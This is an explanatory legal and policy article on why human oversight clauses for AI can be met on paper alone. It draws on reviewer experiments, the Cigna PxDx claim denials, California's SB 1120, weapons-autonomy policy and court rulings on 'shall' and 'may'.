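# Writing human oversight clauses for AI that cannot be satisfied on paper alone

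## What is a human oversight clause, and how can it be satisfied on paper?

A human oversight clause is a provision in a law, a contract or an organisation's policy that requires a person to supervise an AI system, review its output, or be able to stop it. Legislators, armed forces and companies write such clauses because a person may catch the machine's errors and can answer for a decision in a way that software cannot. Most of these clauses are short and general. An organisation can often meet one by appointing a reviewer, adopting a policy and collecting signatures, even if the supervision the drafters intended never takes place. This paper compliance need not involve any lie, since the appointment and signatures may be genuine and the organisation may have done everything the clause's wording requires.

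Four texts show the range of human oversight clauses. The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The reissued text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to certain important decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants, to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. It starts to apply in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. California's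 SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their frameworks for governing those models, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains.

### The parts of a clause

A common type of oversight clause might read, "The operator shall ensure appropriate human oversight of the system where practicable." This invented example entirely omits two of the eight parts that determine a clause's strength, although it sounds firm.

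| Part | What it settles | In the sample clause |
|---|---|---|
| Duty-holder | Which person or organisation the clause binds | "The operator" |
| Operative verb | Whether the clause imposes a duty, gives advice or grants permission | "shall" |
| Required act | What the duty-holder has to do | "ensure … human oversight" |
| Open term | Nothing, until someone applies the word to a case | "appropriate" |
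| Qualifier | How far the duty shrinks, and when | "where practicable" |
| Trigger | Whether the clause applies at all | Only "the system" |
| Proof | What evidence shows compliance | Absent |
| Consequence of breach | What happens to a duty-holder who fails | Absent |

Suppose the clause binds a lender whose AI system approves or rejects 4,000 loan applications a day, and the lender would rather not pay for supervision.

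Satisfying the clause on paper can begin with who counts as "the operator". A vendor built and hosts the system, the lender uses it, and a junior employee watches the queue. Any of the three could be the operator, so a contract that gives the vendor that title moves the duty to a firm that never meets an applicant. The word's meaning varies between documents. The Department of Defense's glossary defines an operator as the individual who operates the platform or weapon, while in a software contract the word would more naturally mean a company.

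"Shall" appears to leave less discretion, but someone has to turn the clause into a staff manual, and the manual may say that employees "should" monitor refusals. The lender's internal auditors then check the staff against the manual and find nothing wrong.

The required act is a bigger problem, because "ensure oversight" doesn't specify what anyone must do. The lender can satisfy it on paper by naming its head of compliance "AI oversight officer" and recording the appointment in the board minutes. If the clause instead required the lender to "review each decision before the applicant receives it", the appointment would plainly not be enough. But one employee could still click through all 4,000 decisions in an eight-hour day, spending about seven seconds on each.

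The word "appropriate" lets the lender decide how much oversight is enough. For example, the lender could write a two-page memo concluding that a quarterly look at the overall refusal rate is appropriate for small loans. That might be right, since a mortgage deserves more attention than a small overdraft, and a drafter who cannot foresee every case has good reason to leave a term open. But it becomes a problem if nobody outside the firm ever tests the memo's conclusion. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) points out that the military phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" also has no formal or agreed definition.

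"Where practicable" then lets the lender avoid whatever duty remains. Its two analysts cannot read 4,000 files a day, so the lender records that individual review is impracticable, though it chose both the volume and the number of analysts. Real drafters use similar phrases. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the consolidated text of the EU provision, contains "when technically feasible" and "as appropriate and proportionate".

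A trigger lets the lender avoid the clause entirely. The lender can call the model a "decision-support tool" and argue that the "system" is the whole lending department, which includes plenty of people. Labels also affect oversight in weapons policy. Under Directive 3000.09, most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials, but weapons with only semi-autonomous modes do not, and the Department of Defense defines a semi-autonomous weapon partly by what it "is intended to" do. According to Just Security, some weapons that are technically capable of full autonomy are fielded as semi-autonomous because of doctrine and policy alone. This need not be dishonest, since the restraint may be real and the directive forbids commanders to use such a weapon as an autonomous one without specific approval. But the classification depends on a decision about how the weapon will be used, and the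 hardware would allow a different use.

The sample clause doesn't specify any proof, so the lender chooses its own evidence, such as the policy, the training slides and a log of sign-offs. None of these shows whether anyone noticed a wrong refusal. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 has a similar provision, under which the military departments certify that operators have been trained to exercise appropriate judgment. The certificate is good evidence of training but poor evidence of what an operator later did with a target on the screen. Before a weapon that needs senior approval enters service, senior officials must also verify that interfaces, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated to allow" that judgment. This is a better test, but it still shows only that operators are able to exercise judgment.

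The sample clause sets no consequence for breach. If it were part of a contract, the general law might provide damages, but the refused applicant is not a party to the contract and the vendor has lost nothing. A drafter could add that a lender in breach "shall prepare a corrective action plan", but a lender that failed to produce one document would then only have to produce another.

### Capability, conduct and performance duties

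Much of this comes down to the kind of duty that the drafter has chosen.

A capability duty obliges someone to make oversight possible. Under Article 14, for example, the people assigned to oversee a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it through a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on military and intelligence uses of AI, similarly defines controllability as "the ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to correct it as needed. A system can meet that definition for years without anyone monitoring it.

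A conduct duty obliges someone to carry out the oversight. Paragraph 5 of Article 14 covers remote biometric identification, the technology that picks a face out of a crowd. It requires measures to ensure that the organisation using the system takes no action on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The two-person check does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum work where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

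A performance duty requires someone to reach a measured result. An invented example is "Reviewers shall catch at least 90 per cent of the errors that an outside tester plants among each month's decisions." Planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them is called a seeded-error test. Neither Article 14 nor Directive 3000.09 sets such a figure for human overseers.

Capability duties are the easiest to satisfy on paper, because installing a stop button is full compliance even if nobody ever presses it. They still matter, because a duty to stop a system means little if the reviewer has no way to stop it. But they don't protect against people simply ceasing to exercise appropriate oversight, which the 2025 International AI Safety Report, as summarised by the House of Lords Library, treats as a passive route to losing control of AI. A conduct duty at least makes someone do the review,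 though that person may spend only the seven seconds per file. Performance duties are the hardest to satisfy with documents alone, but somebody has to decide what counts as an error and check the score, and reviewers may learn to spot the planted cases rather than the real ones.

### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on oversight often describe it by the human's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, the system acts without approval and nobody can intervene.

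Just Security roughly matches these terms to the Pentagon's categories, using drones as examples. Human in the loop corresponds to a semi-autonomous weapon. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's strike on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the final target groups on their screens, although the drones could adjust their flight after losing the radio signal. Human on the loop is closest to an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, which the operator can override. The Russian V2U, a munition that loiters over an area until it finds a target, is an example of human out of the loop because it can reportedly perceive, select and attack targets without an operator. The match is imperfect because the Pentagon also counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous, since they can select and engage targets with no further input.

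The human's position can vary even with the same machine. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", but in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive described an operator who makes the final call on each engagement, which would put that person in the loop. A clause that requires only "a human in or on the loop" therefore leaves the most important choice to whoever deploys the system.

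A human oversight clause is easier to satisfy on paper when nobody would notice the human doing nothing. If the lender's system needs a reviewer to approve each decision and the reviewer goes home, applications pile up and somebody complains. But if the reviewer only has to intervene when something looks wrong, the day's output will look the same without them. Requiring approval at least leaves a record that a human acted, though a click is weak evidence that they thought about the decision.

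### From a promise to a duty

On 30 November 2026 the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the Prime Minister, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out four "guardrails" for the Manchester Compact, an international agreement that Britain hopes to reach during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The first is that AI does what people want, "and we can tell when it is going wrong and step in". The other three are openness about risks and quick reporting of incidents, independent experts who can check that developers are managing the risks, and public confidence that AI is a force for good.

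The promise is worded more strongly than the lender's clause, with an unqualified "must" and "always", but it leaves most of the duty undefined. "Humans" could be the developer's engineers, the customer's staff or a government, and each would need different powers. "Control" could mean approving every action, which would rule out much ordinary software, or having a stop button, which many developers would say they already have. "We can tell" and "step in" read like a capability duty. The promise includes no proof requirement and no penalty, although the guardrails on incident reports and independent checks could develop into a proof requirement.

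A speech doesn't need the detail of a statute. The Prime Minister's Office has announced that the UK's AI Security Institute will publish details of "new international standards" for discussion before the next G20 meeting, which may include some of the missing parts. To bind anyone, the text would have to name who must comply, such as a developer that uses AI to build its next model, state which steps need a person's approval, give an inspector access to the records, and set a fine. Each addition gives somebody a reason to object, and the word "always" may be removed during negotiation.

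### Too little required, or too little enforced

When nobody supervises an AI system despite an oversight clause, the clause may require too little, or it may require enough but go unenforced. One way to tell is to ask whether the duty-holder would win in court if it told the judge the whole truth about what its staff did. If it would win, the clause needs redrafting. If it would lose but no case ever reaches a judge, the remedy is inspections, access to records, penalties or a right to sue. Inspecting compliance with the lender's clause would achieve little, because the inspectors would find all the paperwork in order.

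On paper, the Pentagon's senior review is fairly demanding. Officials named by the Department of Defense must approve a covered autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Outsiders would find it hard to check whether they do. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that in September 2023 a spokesperson would not discuss the process for any particular weapon. The White House memorandum of June 2026, which orders an update within 90 days of the directive that requires the review, states that it creates no right enforceable at law by any party. None of this is evidence that anyone has skipped a review, but if someone had, people outside the government would struggle to find out and could not rely on the memorandum to sue. The directive also lets the Deputy Secretary of Defense waive the review in cases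 of urgent military need. Fielding a weapon under such a waiver would not breach the directive, so anyone who objected would have to challenge its wording rather than its enforcement.

In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature declared an intent "to create more transparency", and a California State Assembly committee analysis called the bill's approach "very light-touch". The law can go wrong in two ways. If a developer publishes a weak framework and follows it, it may have met its duty, and enforcement will not improve matters. Ignoring a demanding framework breaks the law, but an outsider who has only the published text cannot tell whether the developer is following it.

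## What do human reviewers do when a clause requires only their presence?

Many oversight clauses assume that a person who sees a machine's recommendation will notice when it is wrong and do something about it. To check that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) collected 41 laws, bills, guidance papers and other documents on the oversight of government algorithms, then compared the tasks they give people with research on how people use such tools. Much of the later argument about oversight clauses starts from this paper.

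Twenty of the 41 documents, all of them laws or bills, restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Another 14 emphasize officials' discretion to depart from the algorithm. The Wisconsin Supreme Court took this view in *State v. Loomis* in 2016, when it let judges consult a score predicting whether a defendant would be arrested again, provided they used their own discretion. Only seven documents call for "meaningful" human involvement, and none defines the word precisely. The counts are a poor guide to law worldwide, because ten of the documents concern American risk scores for criminal justice and child welfare, and all ten are in the discretion group.

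Green's first criticism is that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask. Officials often use their discretion badly. Judges in several American jurisdictions frequently detained defendants whose risk scores recommended release, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Police in London, by contrast, showed automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. They judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it, and explaining an algorithm's answer can make people trust it more even when it is wrong.

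The other criticism is that oversight clauses make weak algorithms look safe. In *Loomis*, the court worried about errors and bias in the score and relied on judges to correct them. Green thinks it should have asked whether the score was good enough to show to a judge at all. Green therefore proposes "institutional oversight". Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to write a report that explains why an algorithm suits the decision and gives experimental evidence that people can oversee it. The experiments would begin with laypeople and move on to the staff who would use the tool. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. Green's local model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

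An agency would need results to meet this test, so appointing a reviewer would not be enough. But a report is also paperwork, and an agency could design an easy experiment, so the test's effectiveness depends heavily on who reads the report. Green's evidence predates the language models that offices now use, and some of it came from laypeople in online experiments. Later experiments have tested working professionals and newer systems, and the reviewers in them did not simply defer.

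### Professionals with a biased adviser

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a 2024 paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports an experiment with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The researchers first had 528 members of the public do timed sums and play a game that measured how much of a loan they would pay back. They trained simple models on the results to predict who would make a good employee or borrower. The "generic" models used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score, while the "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

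Each professional then chose between two applicants twelve times and earned money according to how one of the chosen applicants had performed. Of the 1,411 professionals, 460 chose unaided, 474 saw a fair model's recommendations, and 477 saw a generic model's. The researchers told the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not protect the applicants. Professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory models as the fair ones. They favoured women when deciding without a model, showed no such preference with a fair model, and discriminated against women with a generic one. The generic models also biased choices against Italians, and the fair models did not remove bias by nationality.

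Yet these professionals often went against the model's advice. Even when it graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, and say that they did not observe automation bias. The reviewers would have scored well under a clause that measured supervision by counting disagreements, even though the model's prejudice still influenced their choices.

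The experiment was artificial, with stakes of a few euros and applicants reduced to six characteristics, but the follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers are still useful to a drafter. Participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for better guidance on when to override. A clause that lets reviewers override, without saying for what reasons, solves neither problem.

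HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports on a University of Washington study in which 528 people screened applicants for 16 kinds of job with simulated AI recommendations. The participants mirrored the racial bias in the recommendations, even when it was moderate.

### Doctors and newer models

Several recent experiments have used doctors, who have more expertise than most reviewers and can form their own view of a case. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer 16 questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw an AI assistant's answer with links to its sources and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

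The most important cases for an oversight clause are the 48 in which the doctor was right and the AI was wrong. The doctors kept their own answer in 31 of them. They did so in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of the sources supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one source seemed to support it. The numbers are small, and because the doctors themselves rated the sources, harder questions may explain part of the gap. Still, these reviewers checked the evidence, as a drafter would hope, and it sometimes misled them.

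Other results vary widely. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), automation bias in its purest form occurred about 7 per cent of the time, and pathologists were generally reluctant to drop a first assessment whether or not the AI was right. Time pressure had no clear effect on how often the bias occurred, perhaps because there were too few cases to detect one, but it seemed to make the bias more severe. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared two versions of OpenAI's o3 model, only one of which worked as an agent with tools. With the agent, physicians' distrust of correct output was far lower (4.6 per cent against 52.9), but their over-reliance on incorrect output was only slightly lower (23.9 per cent against 27.4). The significance test combined both kinds of error, so it doesn't establish that the tools reduced over-reliance.

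The effort needed to disagree also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort, or when they already had a favourable view of AI. On many real review screens, agreeing takes one click while disagreeing requires filling in a form. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, for example, requires written reasons and a supervisor's approval when staff override its child welfare score, according to Green. That may prevent careless overrides, but the experiment suggests that it will also prevent some good ones.

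### 1.2 seconds per claim

The reviewers in all of these experiments at least looked at the case, but former employees of Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, say that its doctors often did not. Insurance laws and regulations in many states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 the investigative newsroom ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that, according to internal records, Cigna's doctors had used a system called PxDx to deny over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

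PxDx was simple technology, already more than a decade old. It compared the diagnosis on a claim with a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for that diagnosis, and flagged any mismatch. Former employees said doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor told the reporters. Cigna called it "incorrect" to say the process let doctors reject claims without examining them. It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that nobody was denied care because the reviews took place after treatment.

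A licensed doctor signed the denials, and a former executive said that Cigna's lawyers had approved the idea. The savings also seem to have depended on doctors not reading the files. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list, and estimated that it would turn down more than 17,800 additional claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a claim. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, reviewed by a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, which is more than the denial would save.

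Cigna's slower reviews were also quick. A later ProPublica story, republished by the doctors' campaign group PNHP, described dashboards from early 2022 that listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve a treatment in advance. Medical directors complained that they could not review cases well in that time.

### California rewrites the clause

California's Health and Safety Code already allowed only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to deny a request for care as medically unnecessary. The provision specifies who may sign a denial, but not what that person must do first. People insured by Cigna sued over PxDx, relying partly on this provision. *New Sheriff in Town?* (Darch, 2026) recounts that a federal court dismissed part of the case in 2025 and let the rest proceed, which leaves open whether the reviews were lawful.

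The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), in force since January 2025, specifies what the reviewer must do. Software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A clinician must make that decision "by reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history where it applies, and the individual circumstances. A doctor who signed fifty denials in ten seconds could not truthfully claim to have done this. The duty also covers claims that arrive after treatment.

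The health-plan part of the bill sets no minimum review time, no maximum caseload and no error rate for reviewers. A doctor could skim a summary for twenty seconds and argue that this counted as reviewing and considering. The regulator could find out, because insurers must keep their tools open to inspection and the regulator must examine compliance during its periodic surveys of each health plan. The regulator can also impose penalties, and a willful violation by a health plan is a crime.

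So far, the visible application of the law consists largely of documents. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) repeats the duty to leave decisions about medical necessity to a clinician. It directs insurers to describe their oversight in their written policies, review the tools periodically and let the department inspect them. Much of the rest concerns discrimination, and the document doesn't describe how an insurer would prove that a doctor had read a file. The department's *Instructions for Utilization Review Policies and Procedures Filings* require insurers to revise any policy language that conflicts with the new law.

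Darch observed in June 2026 that many state laws on AI in health care were so new that nobody had yet enforced them, though the remark did not refer specifically to SB 1120. Georgia has a more direct remedy. If an insurer there fails to meet the physician oversight requirement, the patient's treatment automatically counts as approved. The insurer then loses money on each case it fails to review, even without an inspection.

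### What an override rate can't show

Regulators and journalists often look at how frequently reviewers overrule the machine, because overrides are easy to count. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could receive. Clerks could change a profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, reported that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred.

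An override rate under one per cent looks like rubber-stamping, and it may have been. But a careful reviewer would also change little if the system were accurate, so we can't interpret the rate without knowing how often the software was wrong. If it misplaced one person in two hundred, the clerks could have corrected every mistake and still stayed under one per cent. If it misplaced one in five, they missed at least nineteen of every twenty mistakes.

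The override rate alone also can't show whether an analyst is reversing the right decisions. Suppose that 40 of the lender's 4,000 daily loan decisions are wrong. A careful analyst finds and reverses those 40. Another analyst, who wants to look attentive, reverses 40 at random, which on average corrects less than one error and creates about 40 new ones. Both have an override rate of one per cent. To tell them apart, the lender would need to know which decisions were wrong, for instance from a second independent review or a seeded-error test.

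A minimum override rate would therefore be a bad clause. Some guidance on European data protection law comes close to setting one. Green points out that it warns that a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. An organisation worried about this can tell its reviewers to disagree more. Green also argues that if an algorithm needs frequent overriding before anyone trusts it, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

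Appeal rates are no better as a measure, because a low rate doesn't necessarily mean that the denials were right. Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent of people would appeal a PxDx denial, and former employees told ProPublica that the company knew many patients would rather pay a bill of a few hundred dollars than fight it.

### The reviewer who takes the blame

A reviewer who changes nothing may still be useful to the organisation. In 2019, Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studied the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447, called the operator's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, the human operators of a complex system absorb the blame when it fails, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and its designers.

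Green gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. All three companies behind the system blamed the investigators. So did the police chief, who said on television that the investigation had failed, not facial recognition. He noted that the detective and the commanding officer had been disciplined. He had also admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The investigation seems to have been poor, but the chief and the vendors had chosen to give the detective that system.

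Clauses that name a responsible person can have this effect. In California, an insurer's written refusal to a doctor must include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. The doctor can ring that person and argue, but the clause also puts one employee's name on a decision whose speed the employer sets. Protection for the employee has been harder to pass. On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that addressed protection for clinicians who override decision-support software, and responsibility when they do not, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026).

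The law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price responded to this criticism in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). They accept that adding a person to a machine often fails, and argue that lawmakers go wrong by treating the person as a part that can be slotted in. Adding a person creates a new system of human and machine, with its own ways of failing, and the law should regulate that whole system. Lawmakers should also state what the person is for. A human might be there to correct errors, give reasons, treat the applicant with dignity, accept responsibility or slow things down, and each job needs different support. Someone who has to explain a refusal to a patient needs the file and some time, while only halting a malfunctioning machine requires a working switch and a clear alarm.

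The Cigna case supports their view. The 1.2 seconds resulted from batch signing, a process that never showed the doctor the patient's file, and a monthly scorecard of how many cases each doctor had cleared. A clause telling doctors to be more careful would have changed none of this. But regulating whole systems demands far more of a drafter, who has to know how the work is organised, and of a regulator, who has to inspect it. Green's proposal requires much the same knowledge, but before the system goes into use.

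### When review helps

Staff in Allegheny County caught many of an algorithm's errors. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a period when a technical fault gave call screeners wrong risk scores for some children, and found in 2020 that the screeners were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. Screeners had information besides the score, including what the caller had told them, and supervisors had the authority to decide against it. The errors arose in real work and nobody had planted them, so the study is evidence against any claim that people can never oversee an algorithm.

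Having more time also seems to help, though the evidence is less direct. *AI Consilium* (2026), which summarises the clinical trials, describes one in which physicians who used GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks and also took longer over them. The trial did not vary time separately, so the extra time may have been a result of using the tool rather than the reason for the better scores. In a 2026 trial, doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. But the doctors and the AI together did not automatically do better than the AI alone. As models improve, error correction may become a weaker reason for a review clause in some fields, and drafters will need to decide whether the reviewer is there for one of the other purposes that Crootof, Kaminski and Price list.

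A reviewer's independence can matter as much as time. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, received a PxDx denial for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor reviewed the case and upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier deficiency. Van Terheyden then took the case to a reviewer outside Cigna who read the medical record and could reverse the decision. Seven months after the test, that reviewer found it medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

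## Does "shall" bind where "may" does not?

California's rewritten insurance law requires a clinician to review a patient's circumstances before an insurer denies care as medically unnecessary. If the legislature had written that a clinician "may" review them, insurers could lawfully have skipped the review. "Shall" and "must" are the usual words for creating a duty, but judges have sometimes read "shall" as leaving a choice, and have occasionally read a permissive word as creating a duty. Even where they accept that "shall" is mandatory, the rest of the sentence can make the duty nearly impossible to enforce.

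### The ordinary presumption

In *Lopez v. Davis*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2001) considered a law under which the federal Bureau of Prisons "may" take up to a year off the sentence of a prisoner who committed a nonviolent offence and completed a drug treatment programme. A Bureau regulation ruled out early release for whole categories of prisoner, including those whose offence involved a gun. Christopher Lopez, whom the regulation excluded, argued that the Bureau had to consider prisoners individually and look only at their conduct since conviction. The Court upheld the regulation and contrasted the "may" in this provision with the "shall" that Congress had used elsewhere in the same section, for instance to require the Bureau to provide drug treatment when funds are available.

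"May" therefore allowed the Bureau to decide in advance never to look at certain cases. A clause under which staff "may reconsider any automated refusal" has the same weakness. The lender with 4,000 applications a day could adopt a policy of never reconsidering small loans and still comply.

In *Kingdomware Technologies, Inc. v. United States* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court read "shall" as mandatory. Kingdomware, a veteran-owned small business, had failed to win a contract to supply emergency-notification services to the Department of Veterans Affairs. By law, the department "shall award" contracts to veteran-owned small businesses when it reasonably expects at least two of them to bid at a fair price. The government argued that this left the department some discretion. The Court unanimously disagreed, explaining that "shall" usually "connotes a requirement," while "may" implies discretion.

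The provision opened with a phrase tying it to the department's annual contracting goals. The U.S. Supreme Court held that stating an objective in this way does not change the plain meaning of the operative words. So a preamble saying that people will always remain in control of an AI system would probably not turn "may review" into a duty.

### When "shall" left a choice

*Gutierrez de Martinez v. Lamagno* (1995) arose from a car crash in Colombia involving a federal drug agent. Under the Westfall Act, the Attorney General can certify that a federal employee was doing their job at the time of an incident. The United States then "shall be substituted" as the defendant, according to the Act as quoted in *Osborn v. Haley*, a U.S. Department of Justice brief in a later case. Substitution would have ended the case for the people suing the agent, because the government is immune from claims that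 arise abroad. Read literally, the Act left the judge no role except to make the substitution.

The U.S. Supreme Court nevertheless held that a judge could review the certificate. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's majority opinion observed that "shall" generally means "must" but that legal writers also use it, or misuse it, "to mean should, will or even may", a remark quoted by the lexicographer Bryan Garner. Ginsburg was also unwilling to make judges enter an official's conclusion as their own judgment without any power to check it, which would have made them reviewers on paper only. The Court restated the holding in *Osborn v. Haley*.

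The U.S. Supreme Court's *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005) goes further. The Court took Jessica Gonzales's account as true because the trial court had dismissed the case before hearing evidence. In June 1999 her estranged husband took their three daughters from outside the family home in Colorado, in breach of a restraining order. She contacted the police six times between 7:30 that evening and 12:50 the next morning, and they repeatedly told her to wait. He murdered all three girls and then, at about 3:20 a.m., opened fire at the police station, where officers killed him.

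Colorado law said that an officer "shall use every reasonable means to enforce a restraining order". It also said that an officer with probable cause to believe someone had violated the order "shall arrest" that person, or seek a warrant if an arrest would be impractical. Gonzales argued that this wording gave her a right to enforcement under the US Constitution. The Court rejected her claim by seven votes to two.

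Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion relied heavily on a long tradition of police discretion, which had survived many statutes that seemed to command arrests. Gonzales had also not specified whether the police had to arrest her husband, seek a warrant or use every reasonable means. "Such indeterminacy is not the hallmark of a duty that is mandatory," Scalia wrote. The police did not know where he was, either. Scalia quoted a Washington state court that had distinguished between arresting a violator who is on the scene and investigating to find one who is not, and had said that a duty to investigate would be "completely open-ended as to priority, duration and intensity".

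A clause saying that a hospital "shall" oversee a diagnostic model leaves open whether oversight comes before other work, how long it lasts and how closely anyone must look. "Suspend the model when its measured error rate passes 5 per cent" leaves less to the hospital's discretion because it specifies what to do and when.

Scalia added that even a mandatory duty may exist to benefit the public without entitling any individual to demand its performance. Colorado's statute let a protected person start civil contempt proceedings but included no provision for demanding an arrest. An oversight clause can have the same gap if it binds a lender but gives refused applicants no way to invoke it.

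There are good reasons not to read *Castle Rock* too broadly. The dissenters pointed out that several states had treated domestic violence arrest laws as more mandatory than older arrest statutes. The case also concerned a federal constitutional right, and courts in some states, including Tennessee, have allowed state law claims when police failed to enforce restraining orders. A software company also has no tradition of police discretion to rely on.

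### When a permission carries a duty

The House of Lords' 1880 decision in *Julius v. Lord Bishop of Oxford* concerns the opposite problem. Dr Frederick Julius complained to the bishop that the rector of Clewer, in Berkshire, was using unauthorised rituals and vestments. Under the Church Discipline Act, "it shall be lawful" for a bishop to set up an inquiry on the application of "any party" who complains. The bishop declined, and the Lords held that he was entitled to.

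Lord Cairns, the Lord Chancellor, read "it shall be lawful", despite its "shall", as only making legal what the bishop would otherwise have had no right to do. A drafter who writes "it shall be lawful for the operator to suspend the system" has therefore permitted the operator to suspend it but not required it.

Cairns accepted, however, that circumstances can oblige the holder of a power to use it. In an old bankruptcy case, the law said that the Chancellor "may grant" a commission against a debtor, but the court held that he had to because the creditors would otherwise suffer. In another, churchwardens who "may make a rate" to repay constables' expenses could not refuse to do so. In such cases, a public officer held a power for the benefit of specified people, and the law set out when they could call on the officer to use it. Lord Blackburn expressly applied the principle to the word "may"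 where the power exists to give effect to someone's right, according to the case summary *Julius v Lord Bishop of Oxford and Another*.

Dr Julius could not meet this test. "Any party" would have included people who had never visited the parish, or England, and their complaints could have been trivial. A clergyman might win the case and still be ruined by the costs. Cairns thought a bishop, who had "the oversight of his diocese", was the natural person to decide which complaints deserved an inquiry.

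Suppose a statute says that a benefits agency "may, on the application of a person whose claim the system has refused, order an official to review it". This resembles the bankruptcy case more than the bishop's, because it identifies who benefits and when they can ask, so an English court might well find a duty. But Cairns put the burden on whoever says that the duty exists, and the principle concerns public officers, so a customer relying on a private company's policy would have a weaker argument. A drafter who wants the review to happen should write "must", so that the applicant does not have to sue to establish the duty.

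### A duty that was mandatory but unenforceable

In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that a duty was mandatory and still refused to enforce it, which makes this the most useful of these cases for someone drafting an oversight clause. Under federal law, until Congress decided whether to protect certain roadless areas in Utah, the Secretary of the Interior "shall continue to manage such lands" so as not to impair their suitability for preservation as wilderness. An environmental group argued that the Bureau of Land Management, which manages the land, was breaking this duty by letting people drive off-road vehicles there. The group relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires courts to "compel agency action unlawfully withheld".

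Writing for a unanimous Court, Scalia held that such a claim can proceed only if the agency failed to take "a discrete agency action that it is required to take". A discrete action is a specific act, such as issuing a rule, an order or a licence. A complaint that an agency is running a whole programme badly doesn't qualify. The law must also require the act, but it can let the agency decide the content. Congress once gave the Federal Communications Commission six months to make rules on connecting telephone networks. According to Scalia, a court could have ordered the Commission to issue rules promptly but not told it what to put in them.

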